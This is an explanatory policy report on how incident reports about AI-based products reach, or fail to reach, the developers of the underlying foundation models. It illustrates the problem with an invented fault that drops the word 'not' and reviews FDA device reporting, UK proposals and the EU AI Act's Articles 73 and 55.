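# Getting incident reports from sector regulators back to the developers of the underlying AI models

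## How an AI failure is reported and why the model's developer may not hear of it

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained for general use, on which companies build many products. Most of these companies don't train their own foundation models. A company that makes medical software or a shopping assistant can pay a model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to one, add its own instructions and data, and sell the result under its own name.

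When a product built on an AI model harms someone, the report usually goes to a sector regulator, the authority responsible for one field, such as medical devices, banking, vehicles or consumer goods. These regulators deal with products and the firms that sell them, but the model may come from a company that the regulator does not supervise and the report does not mention. Upstream routing means passing the report, or what it shows, to that company or to a frontier AI authority, a public body such as the EU AI Office that oversees or studies the most capable models. This matters because often only the developer can repair the model, and a fault in one model can affect every product that runs on it.

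### The supply chain and what each party can see

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. The receiving organisation is downstream. Five parties matter for incident reports. The model developer trains the model. A cloud platform, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, often runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. The product maker builds a product on the model, and the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or shop, uses that product in its work. The affected person is at the end of the chain and may not know that an AI model was involved.

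One company can fill several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, where OpenAI develops the model, hosts it and makes the product. In the case of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app, another company built its product on OpenAI's GPT-4. The chain from developer to product can also be longer than it looks from the product end. Cen and colleagues record that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. They had to piece such links together from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. Private deals do not appear in these sources, so a regulator cannot count on public information to identify the model in a given product.

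A developer that sells access to its model directly receives the requests and sends back the answers, but it seldom learns what happened next. If a patient is sent home because of an answer, the developer's logs look the same whether the patient recovered or died. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies monitor the autonomous AI systems they run but may be unable to see the effects further downstream.

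When a deployer uses a model through a cloud platform, the developer may not see the requests either. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service, model developers do not receive customers' inputs or outputs. Customers using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, must allow human review of their traffic, but Amazon does the reviewing and keeps the text for up to 30 days. Microsoft likewise promises its customers that their inputs and outputs are not available to OpenAI or the other developers whose models it sells this way. A hospital or bank has good reason to want such terms, but they leave the developer dependent on somebody telling it when things go wrong. If a deployer downloads a model with openly published weights and runs it on its own machines, no company upstream sees anything.

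The deployer sees the patient come back or the customer dispute the payment, but it seldom knows how the model works or which version answered. The product maker knows its own instructions and settings, but *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how it cannot probe a rented model as it could one built in-house. It also may not know all the instructions the model received, because each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads along with the user's words. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that deployers and users will often be unaware of what others have added.

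In December 2025 the non-profit The Future Society gathered 36 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in London to discuss serious AI incidents. Its account of the session, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, describes the same split. Developers know how the model behaves, deployers see the effects, and confidentiality clauses typically keep each from the other's data. As a result, nobody can tell whether a harm came from the base model, later training on specialised data, how the product maker integrated the model, or how people used it. The account reports expert opinion from a closed-door meeting and contains no measurements, though the cloud platforms' terms support its point about data.

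*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. The data are old, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which accounts for some of the difference. Monitors can count crashes and delays, but a fluent wrong answer causes neither, so users were often the ones who found such answers.

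### One fault in four products

In an invented example, four companies each build a product on the same model: a triage device that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first, a bank's chatbot, a car's voice assistant and a shop's advice tool. After the developer updates the model, it sometimes drops the word "not" from its input.

| Product | What goes in | What the model acts on | What happens | Who receives the report (in the United States) |
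|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage device | "The pain has not gone away" | "The pain has gone away" | A patient waits too long | Food and Drug Administration |
| Bank's chatbot | "I did not authorise this payment" | "I did authorise this payment" | The bank refuses a refund | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Car's voice assistant | "Do not turn off the headlights" | "Turn off the headlights" | The car goes dark on the road | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
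| Shop's advice tool | A label: "Do not mix with bleach" | "Mix with bleach" | A customer breathes in toxic gas | Consumer Product Safety Commission |

Suppose everyone reports the error. The hospital informs the maker of the triage device, and a report reaches the Food and Drug Administration. The maker's engineers occasionally reproduce the error. They cannot look inside the model, so they add an instruction that makes it repeat every denial back to the nurse. The error becomes rarer, the maker records a corrective action, and the file is closed.

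The bank's customer complains about a refused refund. The bank pays, the customer is satisfied, and nobody asks why the chatbot misread a plain sentence. The driver reports that the headlights went out, so the vehicle regulator looks for other complaints about the same make of car, and probably for a wiring fault. The shop customer's report leads furthest from the AI. It names the cleaning fluid, which the customer bought and which caused the injury, and may not mention the advice tool at all.

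Each failure also has a plausible harmless explanation. The patient may have mistyped, the bank's customer may have been confused, the car's microphone may have missed a word, or the shop's catalogue may have contained an error. Only someone who could compare the four cases would see that they are alike, and no one involved can do that. The developer knows the date of the update but doesn't hear about any of the harm.

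### Three links that can fail

The trail can break at identification, at forwarding or at comparison.

The model can't be identified if the report doesn't name it. The affected person is unlikely to know which model was involved, the deployer may not know either, and the form may not include a question about it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers that they need the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it and the location. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Since these systems are meant for AI problems, a form designed for problems with headlights or bank charges is unlikely to do better.

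*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents, which identifies the product by details such as its serial or batch number and software version. These details may not show which model the product was using, because a developer can change the model while the product's version number stays the same, as happens in the example. The developer needs a model identifier, which is a recorded name and version of the model that produced the output. Without one, an investigator also has no way to find the other products at risk. Participants at The Future Society's session thought that investigators frequently cannot tell which system was involved, how someone had modified it, or where else it runs.

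Reports can fail to reach the model's developer when nobody has a duty to pass them on. The regulator has already dealt with the firm it supervises. The product maker might complain to its supplier, but it might equally find a workaround and keep quiet for fear of liability. Experience with voluntary channels suggests that goodwill alone is not enough to get reports passed on. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not share them by default, so a person who finds a flaw affecting several developers has to write to each of them. However, eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations.

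Incident reports also have few routes to a frontier AI authority. The Future Society notes that few established mechanisms connect the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, with regulators that have enforcement powers. Several civil society groups accept reports of AI incidents, but Chan and colleagues observed in 2025 that nothing yet committed governments or companies to respond to those reports.

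Comparison fails when nobody looks at reports from different sectors together. Even if the hospital's report named the model and reached the developer, one missing "not" would look like a chance error, since all language models make some. Four such errors in four unrelated products soon after the same update might be a signal, meaning a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove a cause. The number of reports needed depends on how often the error normally occurs.

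Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments collate AI-related incidents from sector regulators. Governments would then have to decide whether harm from one model across many separate deployments counts as one incident or many, a question that Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for such a collection because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, they hold only what someone has published or volunteered. A case in which a bank customer got their money back, for example, is unlikely to make the news.

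Fixing one link in the reporting chain does not fix the others. If all four forms named the model but stayed in four separate files, the developer would still not learn of the reports. However, a strong forwarding duty could make up for the lack of comparison between regulators, because a developer that received all four reports could compare them itself, provided each one named the model.

Existing law may already close some of these gaps. Carmakers, medical device makers and banks relied on outside suppliers long before they used foundation models, so a duty written for a brake part or a data centre might also cover a model. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for AI systems and for models. Finding out whether any of these laws gets a report to the developer in practice requires checking each sector's rules and record.

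### Model faults and product faults

Even if a report reaches the developer, the developer may be unable to act on it. In the example, the fault is in the model. The update caused it, and it would appear in any product that used the model. A product fault comes from what others have added or done, such as the product's prompts, data or settings, or the way people use it.

Several different causes could produce the same missing word. The shop's tool might strip short, common words such as "not" from labels before storing them, as search software has long done. The bank might have instructed the model to shorten each message to five words. The car maker might have set its speech recognition to discard faint sounds. A nurse in a hurry might have mistyped the patient's answer.

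If the model is at fault, the developer can fix all four products by withdrawing the update or retraining the model. The maker of the triage device can only work around the problem in its own product, which leaves the bank, the car and the shop exposed. If the shop's label storage is at fault, the shop has to make the repair, because the developer cannot edit another company's database. The most the developer can usefully do with the report is send it back down the supply chain.

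To check whether the model update or the product caused the error, an investigator sends the original input straight to the model, without the product's prompts. They do this many times, since a model's answers vary, and then do the same with the version from before the update. If "not" goes missing only in the new version, the update is the likely cause. If it never goes missing, the investigator looks for the cause in the product. The test requires the exact input, the settings and the model identifier, and a sector report may contain none of them.

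The symptoms of an AI failure can be misleading. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's products. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

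Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like one broad decline. Pooled reports can mislead in the same way, because similar complaints about one model can come from several unrelated product faults. Tracing the faults was hard even though Anthropic made both the model and the product and could inspect both. Its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and the bug alone took more than a week to find. The company says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repair possible. Chen and colleagues found similar difficulties inside Microsoft, where many generative AI incidents had to move from one team to another and took on average about 1.7 times as long to bring under control as incidents in other services. When the model and the product belong to different companies, the confidentiality terms between those companies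 are a further obstacle for the engineers.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes risks that arise from how different suppliers' technologies interact and that may stay hidden until the finished system is in use. When a fault arises this way, the model's developer needs the product maker's prompts to reproduce it, and the product maker needs the developer's help to understand it, so a report that reaches only one of them may never lead to a repair.

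## Medical devices: from an adverse event report to the model inside the device

The triage device in the example would come under an existing reporting system. Device manufacturers in the United States have had to report serious harm since 1984, and hospitals since 1991. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out their duties in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers medical software as well as pacemakers and infusion pumps.

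### Who has to report, to whom and by when

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other care facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or other care facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
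| Importer | Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 working days |

If the patient in the example suffers a serious injury while waiting, the hospital has ten working days to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA. If both use all their time, the FDA receives its first report about 44 days after the hospital noticed the problem. Amazon keeps the text sent to the two Claude models mentioned earlier for at most 30 days, so when the report arrives, the exact input may survive only in the hospital's or the manufacturer's logs.

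The process also depends on somebody suspecting the device. The hospital's duty to report begins when it has information that reasonably suggests the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, and a long wait in a crowded emergency department has many possible explanations. If a nurse spots the error and moves the patient up the queue, the hospital may report it voluntarily but doesn't have to. The hospital's duty doesn't extend to doctors' offices.

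Manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. This definition is easy to apply to a pump that stops pumping, but harder to apply to software that is expected to make some errors. Suppose the FDA clears a triage device that misses five in every hundred urgent cases. Each miss is within the specification. If an update raises the number to eight, the device has become worse, but no single missed case shows it. A cautious manufacturer might report every miss, while another might wait until it had measured the decline or a patient had been harmed.

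### A form about the finished device

The mandatory report form, FDA 3500A, has sections for the patient, the event, the device and the manufacturer's findings. The device section includes the brand name, the manufacturer, and the model, catalogue, serial and lot numbers. The model number is the manufacturer's number for its own product. A manufacturer can fill in every box correctly without mentioning the AI model inside the device.

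Later in the report, the manufacturer enters codes for the problem, the kind of component involved and the results of its investigation. The component code identifies the type of part but not its supplier. The manufacturer can therefore record which foundation model the device was running only in the free-text account of the event, and Part 803 does not require this.

The form also has a box for the unique device identifier, a code the FDA introduced so that hospitals and regulators could tell devices apart. The first part of the code identifies the company responsible for the label and the version or model of the device. The second part can include a lot number, serial number or date, and for downloaded software it includes the version number. This is the product's version, so it stays the same if the developer replaces the model behind an unchanged product.

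The FDA publishes these reports, without the names of patients and reporters, in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A model developer could search it for its own model's failures without waiting for somebody to forward them, but it would need to know which devices use the model, because a search for the model's name will miss any report that omits it. Two triage devices from different companies would look like unrelated products even if they ran on the same model.

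The FDA warns users of its MAUDE database that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified, and that the number of reports is not enough to calculate how often a device fails. Many events go unreported, and the database does not record how many times people used a device without trouble. Under Part 803, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, which removes one reason for manufacturers to withhold reports.

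### What the supplier of a part has to do, and what it gets to hear

Part 803 counts a company that makes components as a manufacturer only if the components are devices ready for use. A general-purpose model sold without a medical purpose does not fit that description. Part 803 therefore does not require the model's developer to report to the FDA, nor does it require anyone to report to the developer.

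The regulation does require a manufacturer that receives a report about another company's device to forward it to the FDA with a letter explaining the mistake. The FDA can then work out whose device it was. This rule doesn't help when the report has reached the right manufacturer but the fault lies with that manufacturer's supplier.

Quality-management rules come closer to sending reports back to the model developer. An FDA regulation that took effect in February 2026 makes ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers, part of US requirements. The standard's clause on complaints requires a manufacturer to exchange relevant information with an outside party if it finds that the party's activities contributed to a complaint. If the maker of the triage device traced the missing "not" to the developer's update, it would have to tell the developer.

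The duty begins only once the manufacturer has found an outside cause. In the example, the manufacturer's engineers work around the error and close the file without establishing that the model caused it, so they are not obliged to pass anything on. The standard also binds only the manufacturer, so a developer that received the information would not have to investigate or reply.

Purchasing agreements under the same standard mostly cover information passing from the supplier to the device company. Where applicable, they must include the supplier's promise to announce changes before making them. A device company that buys a custom sensor can expect to get this promise if it asks, but a small company that rents a foundation model on the developer's standard terms is in a weaker position to ask. EU device law also puts the duty to report on the manufacturer.

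### What reports on AI devices have shown so far

Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, examined 266 MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. They sorted each report by its consequences and by whether the problem lay in the device or in how people used it. Of the reports, 16% described actual harm, 66% a hazard that could have caused harm, and 4% a near miss that somebody caught in time.

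Problems with the device accounted for 93% of the reports. The other 7% involved problems with how people used it, which were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. The data going into the device contributed to 82% of events, more than any other factor. For instance, an algorithm cannot read a scan properly if the machine captured it badly.

If reports on products built on foundation models followed the same pattern, and a rule forwarded all of them to the model developer, most would be about other companies' problems. Somebody would have to sort the reports first, or they would need enough detail for the developer to sort them itself. However, the percentages cover only the reports that people chose or were obliged to file, and a bad image is easier to notice than a subtly wrong calculation.

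*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined the adverse event reports in MAUDE for roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. A few devices accounted for most of the reports, which leaves very little information about the rest. The paper's main objection is that a MAUDE report describes one event, whereas an AI device can lose accuracy across many cases because the patients or the hospital's practices have changed since its training.

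Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices in one cohort, or just under 5%. An FDA recall can be a software correction that customers install without returning anything, so the 43 products did not necessarily leave the market. Each recall concerns one manufacturer's product, so the count would not show whether two companies had recalled devices because of the same supplier's error.

Most of the devices in these studies predate foundation models. Typically the manufacturer trained a specialised model for one task, such as finding a suspicious area on a scan, and sold it as part of its product. In those cases the company that received the report could also fix the model. The studies provide a good deal of evidence about how well MAUDE captures AI failures, but they therefore cannot show what happens when the model belongs to someone else.

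### Generative AI enters the device system

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. It contains 26 questions on risk, testing before sale, monitoring after sale, and foundation models. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to use the approaches it discusses.

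Formal FDA policy on generative AI could take several months or years, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The firm notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later.

At least one such device, UpDoc, has already passed FDA review. The agency cleared it on December 23, 2025 (K253281). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a narrow function that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics is a consultancy paid to get such products through FDA review, but the clearance is on the public record.

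According to Innolitics, UpDoc uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol to govern the medical steps. Clearance allows a company to sell a device but does not prove that anyone is using it.

The problem in the example can still occur with a fixed protocol. If the patient says "the pain has not gone away" and the language model passes on "the pain has gone away", the protocol will correctly apply the rule for a patient who is better. The injury report would then describe a device that followed its protocol, and an investigator might check the protocol before the conversation.

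Many uses of foundation models in hospitals may fall outside medical device regulation. Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices. The British regulator has been more specific about software that listens to consultations. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article in the health technology press, cites guidance that products meant solely for transcribing or summarising conversations, drafting letters or suggesting codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as devices. If such a transcription tool drops the word "not", it can put a false statement into a patient's record, but its maker would have no duty under device law to report the mistake.

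### Testing the device and not the model

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This makes sense because the manufacturer's prompts, data and safeguards can make the same model safer or more dangerous, and a high score for the bare model would reveal little about their effect. The agency also has no general power over AI. In the paper's words, the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

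The same choice limits the developer's involvement after something goes wrong. The manufacturer has to prove that the device is safe and answer for it. The FDA can demand that the manufacturer investigate an incident, but the developer remains a supplier, and the agency may have had no contact with it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that a third-party model can determine when a device refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running, while the manufacturer has limited access to information about the model.

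### When the developer changes the model

Question 24 of the paper deals with changes that the model's developer makes. A device manufacturer normally decides when to change its own product, tests the change and, if it is significant, asks the FDA first. When the manufacturer rents the model, the developer can make a change that requires testing, and possibly a request to the FDA, without the manufacturer's agreement or even its knowledge.

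The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes and judge whether they affect safety. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes possible controls on device changes, ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. An intermediate option is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes expected changes and the tests for them in advance. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such plans suit changes that the manufacturer schedules, but are harder to write for updates whose contents only the model's developer knows.

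Covington lists contracts and technical controls among the ways to catch a model update. A contract can keep the model at one version or require notice before a change, and Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate both terms now. As a technical control, Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024 that a manufacturer run the same performance test every night and compare the results, so that it would detect an unannounced change by a cloud supplier the next morning.

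For the triage device, such a test could include "The pain has not gone away" and a few hundred other sentences with a denial in them. On the night after the update, some of the denials would disappear from the output. The manufacturer would have the date of the change, the exact inputs and the wrong outputs, perhaps before any patient came to harm. That is far more than a MAUDE report normally contains, and Anthropic found this kind of specific, reproducible example useful when it traced the faults in Claude Code. The test would only find errors that its writers had thought to include, and the manufacturer would still have to decide whether to send the results to the developer.

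### A trade between testing before sale and monitoring after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. According to Innolitics, the methods under discussion include repeating the manufacturer's original tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and looking for gradual drift in the device's behaviour. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* adds that monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model.

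One of the proposed tests would check whether a device sends patients for urgent care when it should, counting both missed emergencies and needless alarms as failures. Another would run the same case repeatedly and reword it to see whether the answer stays the same. An update that sometimes dropped a "not", as in the example, would probably worsen the results of both.

Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. It adds that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted, and that a serious manufacturer will do it anyway. Innolitics's clients would save money, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising, but it is right that evidence on last year's model is of little use in judging this year's.

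The drawback is that more of the failures would happen while patients were using the device, so how those failures are handled would matter more. Each manufacturer's monitoring would produce good evidence about its own devices, but if performance declined slightly in several devices that share a model, someone would still have to combine the results.

### The master file and the direction of its information

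The FDA's idea for closing the gap between manufacturers and developers is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. Master files already exist for other products. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a partner at the law firm, draws a comparison with the maker of a gel capsule for medicines. The maker might not want to tell its customers what the capsule contains or how it is made, but the FDA needs to know before it can assess a drug that comes in one. A master file lets the maker tell the FDA in confidence.

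For a foundation model, the developer or a cloud platform would submit a file of information about the model directly to the FDA. A device manufacturer that wanted to use the model would get the developer's permission to refer to the file in its own application. The FDA would then read the file alongside the application, and the manufacturer might never see the file's contents. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the manufacturer would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

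Innolitics reproduces the list of contents that the FDA has in mind. The list covers the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its known ways of failing in healthcare, test results for different patient groups, its safeguards and whether audit logs are available. It also includes "update notification commitments", the developer's promises to announce changes to the model. These could solve much of the problem behind Question 24, since a manufacturer that knows an update is coming can test the device before the new version reaches patients.

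All of this information goes from the developer to the FDA and the manufacturer, and nothing on the list would send an incident report back to the developer. A developer could file a complete account of its model, announce every update on time and still not learn that an update had caused a patient to wait too long. The capsule comparison is less reassuring here, because a capsule maker can test a finished batch for most possible faults, while a foundation model's failures may depend on what a patient types.

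One item on the list, the section on how the model fails in healthcare, does give the developer a reason to want reports, because it will soon be out of date if the developer has to write it from laboratory tests alone. The permissions could also help the FDA, since each one would connect a device to a model and the agency could then list the devices that depend on each file. If reports on three of those devices mentioned reversed answers in the same month, a reviewer would have grounds to compare them. The FDA's list would not establish which version had produced each answer, and it would leave out every device whose manufacturer had not used a file.

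Whether developers would take part is uncertain. In Question 25 the FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could become a selling point, because device companies would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. That argument is stronger for a developer that wants medical customers than for one that earns nearly all its revenue elsewhere. A developer might also hesitate if having a file meant receiving incident reports, because a company that knows of a danger and fails to act can face greater legal liability. But the reports would give the developer information it cannot get from its own logs, and a fault does less damage if it is found before it has affected many hospitals.

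### Britain's plan for shared responsibility

The United Kingdom has gone further than a list of questions, though its plans also centre on the manufacturer and the hospital. In September 2025 its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a National Commission on AI in healthcare, chaired by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner. The commission's report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), appeared on September 10. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

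British manufacturers already have to report serious incidents to the MHRA, and since June 2025 the usual deadline has been 15 days, half the American one. Clinicians and patients can report problems themselves through the Yellow Card scheme, which began with side effects of medicines and now also covers devices. The scheme works poorly for AI. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that respondents to the commission's call for evidence complained of underreporting, inconsistent reports and colleagues who did not know the scheme existed. It also reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on surveillance after sale. People who answer a call for evidence tend to have strong views, so these figures do not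 represent all clinicians or patients.

According to HTN, the commission recommends sharing responsibility for safety across the health system, with distinct responsibilities for manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and other partners. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would set out what each must do to control risks. The commission hopes this will stop frontline staff from carrying the whole burden once a product is in use.

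The commission's recommendations include more regular performance reports on AI devices, a better Yellow Card scheme and more sharing of information. It also wants a process for manufacturers to report that a device's performance is declining or that a new risk is emerging. This would help with the triage device that goes from missing five cases in a hundred to missing eight, because the manufacturer could report the decline without having to find a patient whose injury it caused. Manufacturers that break the rules could also face fines.

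The parties that HTN lists do not include the developer of an underlying model. The contract between manufacturer and hospital covers the hospital's reports of harm to the manufacturer, for which American law already sets a deadline. Reporting from the manufacturer to the company that supplies its model would depend on a different contract. A hospital could insist that the manufacturer have one, and a large buyer such as the National Health Service could probably secure it. The recommendations, as HTN reports them, do not require this.

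The details may change as the government puts the recommendations into effect. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches on real products. This phase will focus on monitoring AI devices after sale and managing them throughout their lifecycle. A trial with a device that runs on another company's model could show how much of an incident the manufacturer can explain before it needs the model developer's help.

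## The EU AI Act: separate reporting channels for AI systems and for models

The FDA regulates the device but not the model inside it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both AI systems, such as the finished triage device, and general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models. Some product makers and some model developers must report serious incidents, but they report to different authorities, and neither duty requires the product maker to tell the model's developer.

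### Two reporting duties

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. This duty applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which also covers recruitment, credit scoring and border control, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

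Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible remedies, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as is also the case for American device reports.

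A developer whose model does not count as a systemic risk has no reporting duty under Article 55. If the maker of the triage device had chosen a small model with openly published weights, perhaps no developer in the chain would have had to report to the AI Office.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 mentions model developers' reporting duty but does not cover it. A product maker can learn from the guidance how to report to its national authority, but not what the developer of its model needs to know.

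### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). "Indirectly" matters for foundation models because a wrong answer usually does harm through a product and a person who relies on it.

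According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidance counts a longer hospital stay or treatment to prevent lasting damage as serious harm to health, so the patient in the example would not have to die for the incident to count. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale.

Article 73 sets fixed deadlines for product makers to report incidents. Article 55 sets none for model developers, so their deadlines come from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises the code's deadlines.

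| Event | Maker of a high-risk system, to the national authority (Article 73) | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
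| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, and a company that establishes the cause earlier has to report earlier. Under Article 73, the AI system's maker can send an incomplete report and complete it later. The maker's time can start running when the deployer learns of the incident, so a hospital that waits a week to tell the maker leaves it less time to report. The model developer's time starts only when it learns that its model was involved, so if nobody tells the developer, its deadline never starts to run.

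Of the four products in the earlier example, only the triage device would clearly come under Article 73. The bank's chatbot handles complaints and does not score anyone's credit, so Annex III does not list its use. Cars have their own EU safety rules, and Article 73 does not apply to them. The shop's advice tool is not high-risk, even if its advice puts a customer in hospital.

Article 55 is broader in this respect, because the definition of a serious incident covers any AI system, high-risk or not. If the developer found out that its model had contributed to the shop customer's poisoning, it would have to report the incident to the AI Office. But the shop has no duty under the AI Act to tell anyone, so the developer would probably not hear of it.

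The bank's refused refund is too minor to be reported under either article. Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute about where this threshold should be. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look insignificant alone can be severe in total. Others worry about the burden on companies and on the officials who would read the reports. Minor reports can also help identify a fault in a shared model. Reports from a few hundred customers with reversed sentences could reveal the faulty update before it reached a patient.

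### When sector law takes over

Article 73 contains two exceptions for products already covered by another reporting system. Paragraph 9 covers Annex III systems whose makers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and paragraph 10 covers medical devices. In both cases, makers report only breaches of fundamental rights through the AI Act channel. If a medical device contributes to a patient's death, the maker reports the death under medical device law.

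According to Taylor Wessing, the draft guidance applies the same approach to financial services and critical infrastructure. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) likewise explains that financial firms subject to their own incident rules must file an extra report under the AI Act only for fundamental-rights breaches.

The exceptions save companies from reporting the same facts twice, and a device regulator is better qualified than a general AI authority to judge whether a delay killed a patient. But they also keep reports of many deaths and injuries out of the channel that EU lawmakers created for AI. Suppose the faulty update mostly affected patients with foreign accents, and hundreds of them waited longer than other patients. The maker might have to report this under the AI Act as large-scale discrimination. If the same fault killed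 one patient, the maker would report the death only to the device regulator.

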